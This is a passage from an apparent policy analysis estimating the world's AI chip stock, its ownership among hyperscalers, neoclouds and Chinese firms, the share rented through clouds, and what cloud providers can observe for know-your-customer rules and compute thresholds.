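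The stock responds to a slowdown more gradually than sales do. New compute installed in 2025 was 2.7 times the 2024 amount, according to Epoch AI, while the stock tripled. If about 13 million of the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 were sold that year, and sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, then:

20 million + (2.5 × 13 million) ≈ 52 million H100e at the end of 2026

That figure is an extrapolation, and it would be about 46 million if sales only doubled. But it is consistent with the 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity over a year that Epoch AI reported in November 2026, which would turn 20 million into 52 million. Google's chip shipments also support it. Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about 2.5 times Epoch AI's January estimate for the same quarter of 2025. The number of TPUs rose only from 780,000 to roughly 800,000, so nearly all the growth came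 from more powerful chips and would not have shown up in a register that counted chips without recording their type.

### A forecast built from the supply side

Few estimates of the world total are independent of Epoch AI's. According to a 2026 New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, global capacity is hard to measure because the industry is so opaque. The newspaper relied on Epoch AI and similar groups for its own numbers, so press reports that match Epoch AI's estimates add little evidence.

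*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, estimates chip production from factory capacity instead of sales. Dean expected TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, and the supply of that memory to double each year. He then reduced both rates by a factor of 1.2 because manufacturing was getting harder, which gives about 1.65-fold annual growth in chip production. Chips were also becoming 1.35 times more efficient each year, a trend he took from Epoch AI. Multiplying the two gives growth of roughly 2.25-fold a year.

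| End of year | Dean's estimate or forecast (April 2025) | Total from Epoch AI's sales data |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 million H100e | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.9 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | About 52 million, by extrapolation |

The two estimates differ most for 2023, though they nearly agree on Nvidia. Dean estimates that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e that year, and Epoch AI's table has 1.1 million. But Dean assumed that Nvidia had 60% of the market, which leaves 0.8 million for other chipmakers, mostly Google. Epoch AI's table gives Google only 0.2 million and has no data for the others. Dean also counts about 2 million H100e from before 2023, while Epoch AI's figures begin in 2022 and include only 0.3 million for that year. These differences mattered less as the stock grew, and the two figures for March 2025 are 10 million and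 9.6 million.

Dean also defines AI chips more narrowly, leaving out those with less than about a quarter of the H100's performance, such as Google's TPUv5e and the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China. Those chips account for roughly 0.9 million H100e in Epoch AI's data, or nearly half of the gap at the end of 2025. Most of the gap at the end of 2026 exists because companies have added compute faster than Dean expected. Reaching his forecast of 100 million H100e for the end of 2027 would take less than a doubling from the extrapolated figure.

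### Checking the total against electricity

Power use offers another way to check the total. Epoch AI's January release put the combined power rating of all the chips at over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100e. Data centers need roughly twice the chips' rated power, about 1.3 kilowatts per H100e, because they also run servers, networks and cooling. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100e works out to 1.1 kilowatts each. Earlier Epoch AI figures put the compute running at the end of 2025 at between 12 and 16 million H100e, which would need between 13 and 21 gigawatts at 1.1 to 1.3 kilowatts each. Dean's forecast of 15 gigawatts for that date falls within this range.

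According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI compute drew tens of gigawatts worldwide by July 2026, comparable to New York state's consumption. These figures roughly agree in size, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a stock of 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) from one of 25 million. How much compute a gigawatt supports depends heavily on the age of the chips. A one-gigawatt data center would hold about 0.4 million H100e if filled with A100s, Nvidia's leading chips until 2022, and about 0.9 million if filled with B300s.

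Most of the power estimates also start from the same chip counts, so they can't independently check those counts. An independent check would need metered electricity use for AI data centers alone. Europe's energy register comes closest to providing this of any scheme now in force, but it doesn't separate AI chips from ordinary servers.

### What the total misses and what it overstates

Epoch AI's dataset omits several chipmakers whose chips Epoch believes together provide less than 10% of the world's AI compute. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably old models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Microsoft also has its own chip but says little about it. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi3 chips in 2025, each about equal to an H100 on paper, but wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in the middle of that year. Startups such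 as Cerebras and Groq sell chips designed to run AI models with fast response times. Epoch bases the 10% ceiling on limited research and on the reasoning that any company as large as AMD in this market would be well known. If the ceiling is right, the omitted chips add at most about 2 million H100e to the total at the end of 2025.

The count also excludes gaming graphics cards, although people use them for small AI projects. Nvidia has recently earned close to 90% of its revenue from data centers, so its cards for gamers, designers and cars bring in far less, and they are less suited to large AI systems. Leaving them out probably has little effect on the world total. It matters more for a treaty that aims to control clusters of 16 H100e, which somebody could try to build from shop-bought cards.

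The total overstates working compute because chips take time to install. If the stock grows by a factor g each year and installation takes L years, the share of chips already running is g^(−L). At 2.6-fold annual growth, that share is 79% with a lag of one quarter and 62% with a lag of two. Of an estimated 52 million H100e at the end of 2026, perhaps 32 to 41 million are running. If growth slowed, the uninstalled share would fall even if installation took just as long.

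The figures for different companies also count chips at slightly different times. Nvidia's sales figures count only chips delivered to buyers. Epoch AI's TPU estimates follow Broadcom's production. Amazon's term "landed" could mean either delivered or running. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, a three-month difference in timing changes a company's apparent sales by about 25%, which can distort comparisons between owners more than it distorts the total.

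Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have broken down or gone out of service, but this has little effect on its estimate. Estimates of a chip's working life range from three to six years. Chips sold in 2022 make up less than 2% of the January total, and those sold in 2022 and 2023 together make up about 9%. If all of them stopped working by the end of 2026, the extrapolated stock would shrink by only 3%. Chips from 2024 will matter more in a few years, especially if growth slows. A retired chip may also be resold, in which case it changes owners but stays in the world's stock.

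### Choosing the unit

Epoch AI measures compute in eight-bit operations because major AI developers now widely use eight-bit numbers to train and run models. Using sixteen-bit numbers instead would rarely change the comparison, because most chips would slow down by the same factor. The H200 has 76% more memory than the H100, but Epoch AI counts each as one H100e, partly because Nvidia doesn't publish separate sales figures for them. To estimate how much memory chipmakers had shipped, Epoch AI had to model the shift from the H100 to the H200 using six public data points.

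Buyers care about memory, which H100e does not measure. A B300 and a B200 both count as 2.53 H100e, but Epoch AI estimates that a B300 costs about $6,000 more, chiefly because of its extra memory.

Memory matters so much because, to write a reply, a chip has to repeatedly read from memory the model's weights and everything the model has to keep in view. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, add to this by building up long records of what they have done. The largest models also run across many chips, which must exchange data constantly. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as calculation speed. Using this measure, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while eight-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The average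 H100e of late 2026 can therefore serve about 1.8 times as much agent work as the average H100e of a year earlier.

The share a regulator sees could differ by a similar margin. Suppose it sees 60% of the world's eight-bit compute, and the chips it sees are newer and can run twice as many agents per H100e as the rest. It then sees 75% of the capacity to run agents. If the newer chips are the ones it can't see, it sees only 43% of that capacity.

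Existing thresholds don't account for this. The old American cluster threshold worked out to the same number of H200s as H100s, even though the H200s could run more agents. A threshold based on agent capacity would be hard to write because that capacity depends on the model. When Epoch AI estimated whether demand would outrun the world's supply, it had to assume that all the chips were running one model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot. A different model would have given a different total for the same chips.

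## Who owns the AI chips?

Nobody publishes a register of AI chip owners either. Epoch AI starts from its estimated world total and estimates who bought each chip designer's output. Google's TPUs are easy to assign because, until recently, Google kept all of them. Nvidia's sales are the difficult part, because Nvidia is the largest supplier and sells to a wide range of customers.

"Owner" has a loose meaning in these estimates. Epoch AI credits chips to the company that controls them, without applying a legal test, and credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than the customer renting them. It credits all of Colossus 2 to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, Oracle is reportedly buying the chips, while Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site. These ambiguities hardly affect the totals, but a law requiring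 "the owner" to report would have to specify which company must file.

### Dividing up Nvidia's customers

In most quarters Nvidia tells investors what share of its data-center revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half, but the figure doesn't always cover the same companies. Through most of 2025 it covered "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia put "hyperscalers" at slightly over 50%, and its finance chief explained that this meant the top five, which include Meta. Meta accounts for more than a tenth of Nvidia's data-center revenue, so if the other four account for half, all five account for about 60%. Reading the 2025 figure as covering all five would undercount the hyperscalers' chips by more than a million H100e.

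Nvidia's regulatory filings also mention its largest direct customers, but these are often companies that assemble servers for others. About a fifth of its revenue in the last financial year came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, and Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-center part of this was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The "half" is therefore Nvidia's estimate of where its chips end up, based on purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales records.

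To split the half between companies, Epoch AI uses estimates from two sets of analysts. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft provided 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta 9.3%, Amazon 7.5% and Google's parent company, Alphabet, 5.6%. The research firm Omdia estimated the number of chips each company bought in 2024: 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. Omdia's total is well below Epoch AI's own count for that year, so only the proportions are useful. When scaled to 45% of Nvidia's revenue, they give Microsoft 18% and Meta 8.4%, close to Bloomberg's figures. Data centers brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so dividing a company's share of total revenue by 0.88 gives its share of data-center revenue.

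These estimates end in early 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. To update the split, Epoch AI compared it with the companies' spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11%, chips would have taken a smaller part of Meta's budget in 2025 than in 2024, which is hard to believe during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It also raised Amazon's and Google's shares slightly, because Nvidia's disclosures left room for it, and set Oracle's at 7–8%.

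The table repeats the check in simplified form, with Nvidia's 2025 data-center revenue assumed to be about $200 billion. That figure follows from Epoch AI's remark that $10 billion was about 5% of the revenue.

| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-center revenue through 2024 | Share in 2025 | Implied Nvidia spending, 2025 | Capital spending, 2025 | Nvidia's part of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | $42 billion | $110 billion | 38% |
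| Meta | 11% | 13% | $26 billion | $72 billion | 36% |
| Google | 8% | 9% | $18 billion | $90 billion | 20% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% | $18 billion | Highest of the five, but includes warehouses | Unclear |
| Oracle | About 5% | 7–8% | $15 billion | $35 billion | 43% |

The last column looks reasonable. Google spends less of its budget on Nvidia because it also builds data centers for its own chips, and Oracle spends more because it leases its buildings. But the check can do little more than rule out large errors. When Epoch AI instead estimated chip purchases from capital spending, it got 18% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta, two or three points lower than the shares it uses. The evidence for Amazon and Google is mostly press reports of Nvidia orders worth $10 billion or more each.

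### Allowing for bulk discounts

A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because big customers pay less. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less for servers than neoclouds do. Let P be the full price, d the hyperscalers' discount, and h their share of the chips sold. The average price across all customers is then:

average price = h × P(1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P(1 − hd)

Dividing Nvidia's revenue by this average gives the right number of chips overall but too few for the hyperscalers, who really pay P(1 − d). The correction is the ratio of the two prices:

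P(1 − hd) ÷ P(1 − d) = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

With h = 0.5, a 5% discount gives 0.975 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.03, and a 10% discount gives 0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06. Epoch AI therefore raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3–6%. Other buyers paid more than the average, so Epoch AI multiplies their counts by 1 − hd, which lowers them by 2.5–5%.

h is a share of chips, but Nvidia discloses shares of revenue. Redoing the algebra with a revenue share s gives 1 ÷ (1 − d(1 − s)), which is 1.03 to 1.05 for s = 0.5, so using the revenue share as h makes little difference. Before dividing the pool, Epoch AI also removes the slower chips that Nvidia designed for China, since American hyperscalers have no reason to buy them.

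### Turning CoreWeave's megawatts into chips

CoreWeave is the easiest large owner to count, because as a listed company it has published the size of its fleet. It disclosed that it had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. For 2024 this gives:

250,000 − 53,000 = 197,000 GPUs added

360 − 70 = 290 megawatts added

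290,000,000 watts ÷ 197,000 GPUs ≈ 1,472 watts per GPU

Nearly all of these were H100s or H200s, which are rated at 700 watts each, so about half of the power went to other equipment. Epoch AI's separate estimate from server specifications is 1,454 watts per GPU (1,275 watts times 1.14 for other computing equipment). The close match also suggests that CoreWeave's megawatts cover only computing equipment, since including cooling would have made the power per chip higher.

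In 2025 CoreWeave gave quarterly updates on its megawatts but not on its chips. Its capacity rose by 490 megawatts, to 850. How much compute that represents depends on the chips:

490 megawatts of H100s: 490,000,000 ÷ 1,472 ≈ 333,000 chips ≈ 333,000 H100e

490 megawatts of B200s: 490,000,000 ÷ 2,080 ≈ 236,000 chips ≈ 596,000 H100e

Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China and installed them five weeks to three months later. That gives about 247,000 chips for the year, or 508,000 to 556,000 H100e, and brings CoreWeave's running total to about 781,000 H100e.

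CoreWeave also had chips waiting for new buildings to open, which bring its total to about 852,000 H100e. Epoch AI's text describes these as 79,000 GPUs, but including them raises its totals for CoreWeave by only about 23,000 GPUs, or 71,000 H100e. The 79,000 figure was probably meant to be in H100e.

Two rough checks support the result. At typical rental prices and 80% use, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. Applying the ratio of compute to power at the Abilene campus gives 734,000 H100e, 6% below the estimate for running chips.

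Few other owners publish enough to calibrate the conversion from megawatts to chips in this way. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) multiplies the server's power by anywhere from 1.00 to 1.35 to account for other equipment. A B200 might then need between 1,833 and 2,475 watts, so the same number of megawatts could power about a third more chips at the low end of that range than at the high end.

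Epoch AI bases its figure for xAI on its own estimates of when the Colossus sites came online, which add up to about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. This figure excludes most chips that xAI had received but not yet switched on.

### Custom chips, AMD and China

Google gets all TPUs made through 2025, and Amazon gets all of its own Trainium and Inferentia chips. The ownership of these chips is therefore almost certain, even though their number isn't. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs amount to almost 4 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

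The evidence on who owns the chips is weakest for AMD. Epoch AI bases its 2024 shares on Omdia alone, which estimated that about half the units of AMD's main AI chip went to Meta that year, 30% to Microsoft and just over 10% to Oracle. Epoch AI applies the same shares to 2025 with wide uncertainty ranges, such as 30–60% for Meta. AMD sells so much less than Nvidia that even a large error in these shares would barely change the global split.

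The estimate for Chinese companies includes all of Huawei's AI chips, assuming that Huawei sold everything it made and almost nothing abroad. It also includes the chips that Nvidia and AMD designed for China, and 10–20% of Nvidia's A100s, sold before export controls began in 2022. Nvidia's official sales to China were about 400,000 H100e. Together with the 530,000 H100e that Huawei is thought to have made in 2025, they account for most of the Chinese total of 1.12 million H100e. This total is just over 5% of the world's compute, a share that has fallen over time.

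The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and arrives at about 2.8 million H100e (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), two and a half times what Chinese companies officially own.

### The result at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or 14.3 million of 20.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e). CoreWeave's 0.85 million and xAI's 0.55 million bring the total to 15.7 million. Of the remaining 4.5 million, China has 1.12 million and everyone else has 3.36 million.

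| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share of world total | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5.0 million | 25% | Certain who owns the TPUs, less so how many exist |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% | Analysts' shares, checked against spending |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | About 7.0 million | 35% | The rest of the five's 71%; Oracle's part is the weakest |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% | Company disclosures |
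| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% | Site estimates, probably too low |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.12 million | 6% | Depends mainly on Huawei's output |
| Others | 3.36 million | 17% | Whatever is left over |

The hyperscalers' 71% consists of about 60% of Nvidia's compute (roughly 7.8 million of 13 million H100e) and nearly all of the TPUs and Amazon chips. An error in the number of custom chips hardly affects their share, because it changes the total as well. If Google had only 3.1 million H100e in TPUs, the five hyperscalers would still hold about 70%. An error in dividing Nvidia's sales has more effect. If the five owned 55% of Nvidia's compute instead of 60%, their share of the world total would drop to about 68%, and the 3.36 million H100e in the "Others" row would grow by a fifth.

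Early reports of the same dataset gave a lower figure. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), published on April 10, has "more than 60%", and an Epoch AI newsletter has "about two-thirds", up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The reason is a mistake in the arithmetic. Epoch AI (2026) announced on April 15 that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Others" category, so it had counted about a million H100e twice. The correction took them out of the total:

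before: 14.3 million ÷ 21.2 million ≈ 67%

after: 14.3 million ÷ 20.2 million ≈ 71%

The hyperscalers' own chips were the same in both versions. Readers who compare an article from early April with a later one could easily mistakenly think that ownership had become more concentrated within weeks.

### The owners without names

The "Others" category is a remainder, so it includes any chips that Epoch AI fails to credit to named owners such as Microsoft or xAI. It also includes the roughly 660,000 H100e of chips smuggled to China. Regulators seeking information about the compute in this category would first have to find out whom to ask.

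Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia chips in this group. The chips are probably spread across many small firms. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is true of its chips, those 15 companies own less than 0.85 million H100e in total, and other owners hold at least 2.5 million of the group's 3.36 million. If neoclouds do own most of the group, a good part of it must belong to firms in Asia or to companies too small to rank among those 15.

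Another large group of buyers is "sovereign AI", Nvidia's term for projects that a government outside the United States supports to strengthen its country's AI industry. These projects provided 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. Nvidia probably sold between 8 and 9 million H100e that year, so if the projects paid normal prices, they bought about 1.3 million, well over a third of the "Others" category. Nvidia lists Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main countries. The machines mostly belong to companies rather than states. Many of these companies are neoclouds, so the two groups overlap, and nobody has published figures that would separate them. Government backing is a mild advantage for regulators, since at least one government knows that the project exists.

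The rest belongs to businesses that want their own machines for privacy or control, and to scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories. Tesla, one of the few to publish a number, reported having the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for training in September 2025, less than 4% of the category.

### What is changing

From 2026, Google no longer owns every TPU. Broadcom took $21 billion in orders from Anthropic in late 2025 and early 2026, and its chief executive spoke of supplying Anthropic with one gigawatt of TPU compute in 2026. Epoch AI assumes 1,700 watts per chip, which gives about 600,000 TPUv7s, or 10–20% of the year's expected TPU production. At 2.3 H100e each, that would be about 1.4 million H100e, more than either CoreWeave or xAI owned at the end of 2025. The old rule of crediting all TPUs to Google would assign these chips to the wrong company. Their location also seems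 less simple than usual. Epoch AI links the order to a data center that the developer Fluidstack is building in partnership with Anthropic, and calls the ownership structure complicated.

Nvidia's sales to its other customers have also been growing quickly. In 2026 Nvidia began reporting one figure for "hyperscale" and another for AI clouds, industry and other businesses, so the split no longer has to come from remarks to investors. The first three rows below are worked back from the growth rates that the investor Tunguz quotes from Nvidia's finance chief and those in S&P Global (2026) and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

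| Quarter ending | Hyperscale revenue | Other data-center revenue | Hyperscale share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $24.1 billion | $16.9 billion | 59% |
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 69% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 57% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 55% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% |

The July 2025 row agrees well with Epoch AI's shares for 2025, which add up to 59–60%, but the October 2025 row doesn't. Nvidia said that the top five provided slightly over 50% in the following quarter, and a drop from 69% in three months is implausible. Either the new category includes more than five companies, or customers' purchases from Nvidia vary more from quarter to quarter than the yearly shares suggest. Customers outside the new category have gained a lot of ground since October 2025, as their purchases nearly tripled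 in a year. The split has hardly changed within 2026, and in the latest quarter hyperscale revenue grew faster, by 23% against 18% for the rest.

Remarks to investors remain less precise. Estrada (2026) reported in Fortune in August that Nvidia's finance chief said customers other than the hyperscalers made up about half of the data-center business, but their share was 45% in the results from the day before. Epoch AI had to rely on earlier disclosures of "approximately 50%" for 2024 and 2025, which could easily be off by as much.

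Hyperscalers are also still expanding. CIO Dive reports that Amazon's cloud division plans to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs. If all of them were Blackwells, they would add about 5 million H100e, as much as Google owned at the end of 2025.

Because the stock grows so quickly, a change in who is buying soon becomes a change in who owns. Suppose the world adds 32 million H100e in 2026, which would take the total to about 52 million, and the five hyperscalers buy 60% of them:

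(14.3 million + 0.6 × 32 million) ÷ 52 million ≈ 64%

That would undo in one year nearly all of the increase since early 2024, when the share was 63%. The fall will probably be smaller, because the hyperscalers are buying more than half of Nvidia's output and still keep most of the TPUs and all of Amazon's chips. If they bought 65% of the new compute, they would have about 68% of the total at the end of the year.

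## How much is rented through clouds, and what do cloud companies see?

A know-your-customer rule for cloud companies covers only the chips that one company rents to another. It would miss Meta, which had no cloud business at the end of 2025, but would cover nearly all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. To estimate the rule's coverage, researchers need to know who uses the chips as well as who owns them.

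### How much the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025, including for research, training and running their finished models. The last column compares these estimates with the 16 million H100e that would have been running worldwide if installation took one quarter.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of running compute |
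|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of running compute. If installation took two quarters, only 12 million H100e would have been running, which would raise OpenAI's share to about 15% and the five developers' combined share to 51%. The combined figure is too high, because a longer delay would also have left Google and Meta with fewer working chips to give their labs. With the longest delays that Epoch AI considers likely for those two companies, the total falls to about 5.6 million H100e, or 47%. The leading developers therefore probably used less than half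 of the world's running compute, though in some scenarios only slightly less.

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is among the better supported, because OpenAI has published its power capacity for three years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the power into a number of chips much as it does for CoreWeave, assuming the mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling. In most runs of its Monte Carlo sampling, it assumes the 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment. In a tenth of them, it assumes the figure also includes cooling and other building loads, which leaves less power for chips. It also allows for rounding and for delays in installing newer, more efficient chips.

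OpenAI's cloud spending gives a second estimate of its compute. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.64 million H100e at typical rental prices, close to the power-based estimate. For 2024, the spending-based estimate is 506,000 H100e, about a third higher than the power-based estimate of 384,000.

Anthropic hasn't published its capacity. Epoch AI relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and it uses a wide range because OpenAI is a competitor. Roughly half of that power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver less compute per megawatt than Nvidia's newest. The median inputs give:

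1,377 megawatts × 865 H100e per megawatt ≈ 1.19 million H100e

Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, but the memo implies it had about three-quarters as much power. Much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, and custom chips are cheaper to rent. Its sites give a rough lower limit on that capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had installed 470,000 H100e at a campus in Indiana built for Anthropic.

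For the labs inside Google and Meta, Epoch AI starts with the chips the parent company owns, then multiplies by the share that is running and the share that goes to the lab:

DeepMind: 4.98 million × 69% × 46% ≈ 1.58 million H100e

Meta: 2.31 million × 74% × 52% ≈ 0.89 million H100e, plus about 0.09 million rented from others

The last percentage in each line is largely guesswork. In mid-2025, some analysts thought Meta used 50–60% of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI assumes the lab's share was between a third and 80%, and calls this range "pretty rough". SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because it has stated how many chips its Colossus sites hold.

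### Dividing the stock

Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the world's AI compute is rented out. Combining Epoch AI's figures on who owns compute with its figures on who uses it can give a partial estimate. A chip counts as rented here if an outside customer can run its own software on it. Heim and colleagues similarly don't count services that offer only a ready-made model as compute providers. So when a business pays Google for answers from its Gemini model, the compute counts as Google's own use.

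This distinction matters for Google. Alphabet told investors that about half or just over half of its machine-learning compute would go to Google Cloud in 2026, and the split in 2025 was similar. Alphabet hasn't made clear whether it is measuring power, money or computing speed. Google Cloud also sells Gemini to businesses, which Epoch AI thinks took about 35% of the cloud half (range 20–60%). The rest covers rentals and other companies' models that Google hosts, so treating all of it as rented gives a slightly high figure:

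5.0 million × 50% × 65% ≈ 1.6 million H100e rented out

Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle owned about 7 million H100e between them and rented out at least about 1.4 million. Oracle mainly rents its chips out. Microsoft and Amazon also run their own AI labs and put AI into their products, and Epoch AI calls the ranking of these uses "quite unclear". The minimum is based on the chips supplied to OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e came from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Even if CoreWeave's entire running fleet of about 0.78 million had gone to OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle would have had to supply nearly a million. Amazon supplied another 0.47 million to Anthropic in Indiana.

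The table applies these figures to all chips sold by the end of 2025, in millions of H100e. This assumes owners will divide the chips they haven't installed yet the same way as the ones already running.

| Owner | Stock | Rented out | Used by the owner | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 1.6 | 3.4 | – |
| Meta | 2.3 | – | 2.3 | – |
| xAI | 0.55 | – | 0.55 | – |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 0.85 | – | – |
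| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | 7.0 | At least 1.4 | Unknown | 5.6 |
| Chinese companies | 1.1 | Unknown | Unknown | 1.1 |
| Others | 3.4 | Unknown | Unknown | 3.4 |
| World | 20.2 | 3.85 (19%) | 6.25 (31%) | 10.1 (50%) |

The rented share could therefore be anywhere from 19% to 69%. Most of the unknown compute probably belongs to companies that rent out much of what they own, including the many neoclouds among the "Others". If outside customers rented two-thirds of the compute held by Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and the "Others", and half of the Chinese total, the worldwide share would be 49%. About half is a sensible working estimate, but the evidence fits 40% or 60% nearly as well.

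Rented compute is unusually concentrated among a few customers. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100e, or 18% of the world's running compute if chips take one quarter to install, and rented nearly all of it. A KYC rule that produced good records on those two companies would therefore cover almost a fifth of the world's running compute. Epoch AI points out that if the two had a 20% share and kept growing a third faster than the world total, their share would reach about 80% within five years. A KYC rule would cover less of that if they moved from renting to owning. Anthropic has already ordered TPUs, and OpenAI is reportedly interested in investing in its own compute.

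Chips also move between in-house use and rental. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and Epoch AI says Meta may start selling cloud capacity too. Such deals give outsiders access to the chips, but they also create customer records that didn't exist before.

### What the cloud company can observe

Cloud companies need to know a good deal about their customers to bill them and keep the machines working. To find out what they record, Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

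| Information | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Often |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, to monitor the cluster | Yes, but the work runs less efficiently |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Yes, but the work runs less efficiently |
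| The customer's code, data and model design | No | Not applicable |

The billing record is the hardest to fake, and it is enough to set an upper limit on what a customer has computed. Suppose someone rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

10,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 2,592,000 ≈ 5.1 × 10^25 operations

The cloud company can tell from the bill alone that this customer didn't cross the old American training threshold of 10^26 operations on these chips. But the customer could have crossed the European threshold of 10^25 by running them at only a fifth of full speed. To estimate the number of operations more closely, the company can check how busy the chips were or how much power they drew.

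Working out what the chips were doing is harder. A large training run normally keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with regular bursts of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Researchers have trained software to recognize these patterns, and one classifier was 95% accurate at telling apart AI jobs that used ten different model designs. Heim and colleagues doubt that it would do as well in a commercial data center, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even 95% accuracy could be too low. If 1,000 large jobs included 10 that customers were legally required to report, and the software misclassified 5% of each kind, it would flag about 50 jobs that didn't need reporting along with nine or ten that did. Cloud companies could ask customers to declare what they are doing and investigate only when the patterns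 don't match the declaration.

Heim and colleagues are fairly confident that cloud providers can spot large-scale training and inference. They make no such claim for the later stages of training, when a developer refines a model on less data. Providers also can't tell what data a customer used without looking at it, so they could not have checked the lower threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Nvidia's H100 and some other chips have a protected area that could let a customer prove a specific fact about a job while keeping the rest secret. In 2024 Heim and colleagues considered this method promising but unproven in everyday use.

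Customers could get around a training threshold by splitting rentals between suppliers, which is also a weakness of the American remote-access rule. Someone could rent 10,000 H100s from each of ten providers in turn, for about 18 days each at a third of full speed, and pass the partly trained model along. The training would use 10^26 operations in total, but each provider would record only a tenth of that. Heim and colleagues argue that it would be difficult to find enough large providers and move the work between them unnoticed. But they still recommend that providers record how fast a customer can compute as well as how much it has computed, since splitting the work this way doesn't reduce the speed at each provider. With a speed threshold, each of the ten providers would know it was serving a large customer.

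A company that uses its own chips has the same records, but no independent party holds them. This was true of at least 31% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Heim and colleagues see a similar problem where a cloud company has close financial ties to the developer it serves, as Microsoft does with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, because both sides profit from fast progress and could agree to misreport. They suggest protecting whistleblowers and, where necessary, sending in inspectors.

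### Resale and leasing

Cloud companies know whom they bill, but that customer may be another cloud company. One customer provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Epoch AI is almost certain that it was Microsoft. Microsoft rents some of the capacity it gets from neoclouds such as CoreWeave to its own customers. CoreWeave could therefore verify its largest customer's identity and still not know who was using many of its chips. Regulators would have to get those users' names from Microsoft, which they can do only if their law covers both companies.

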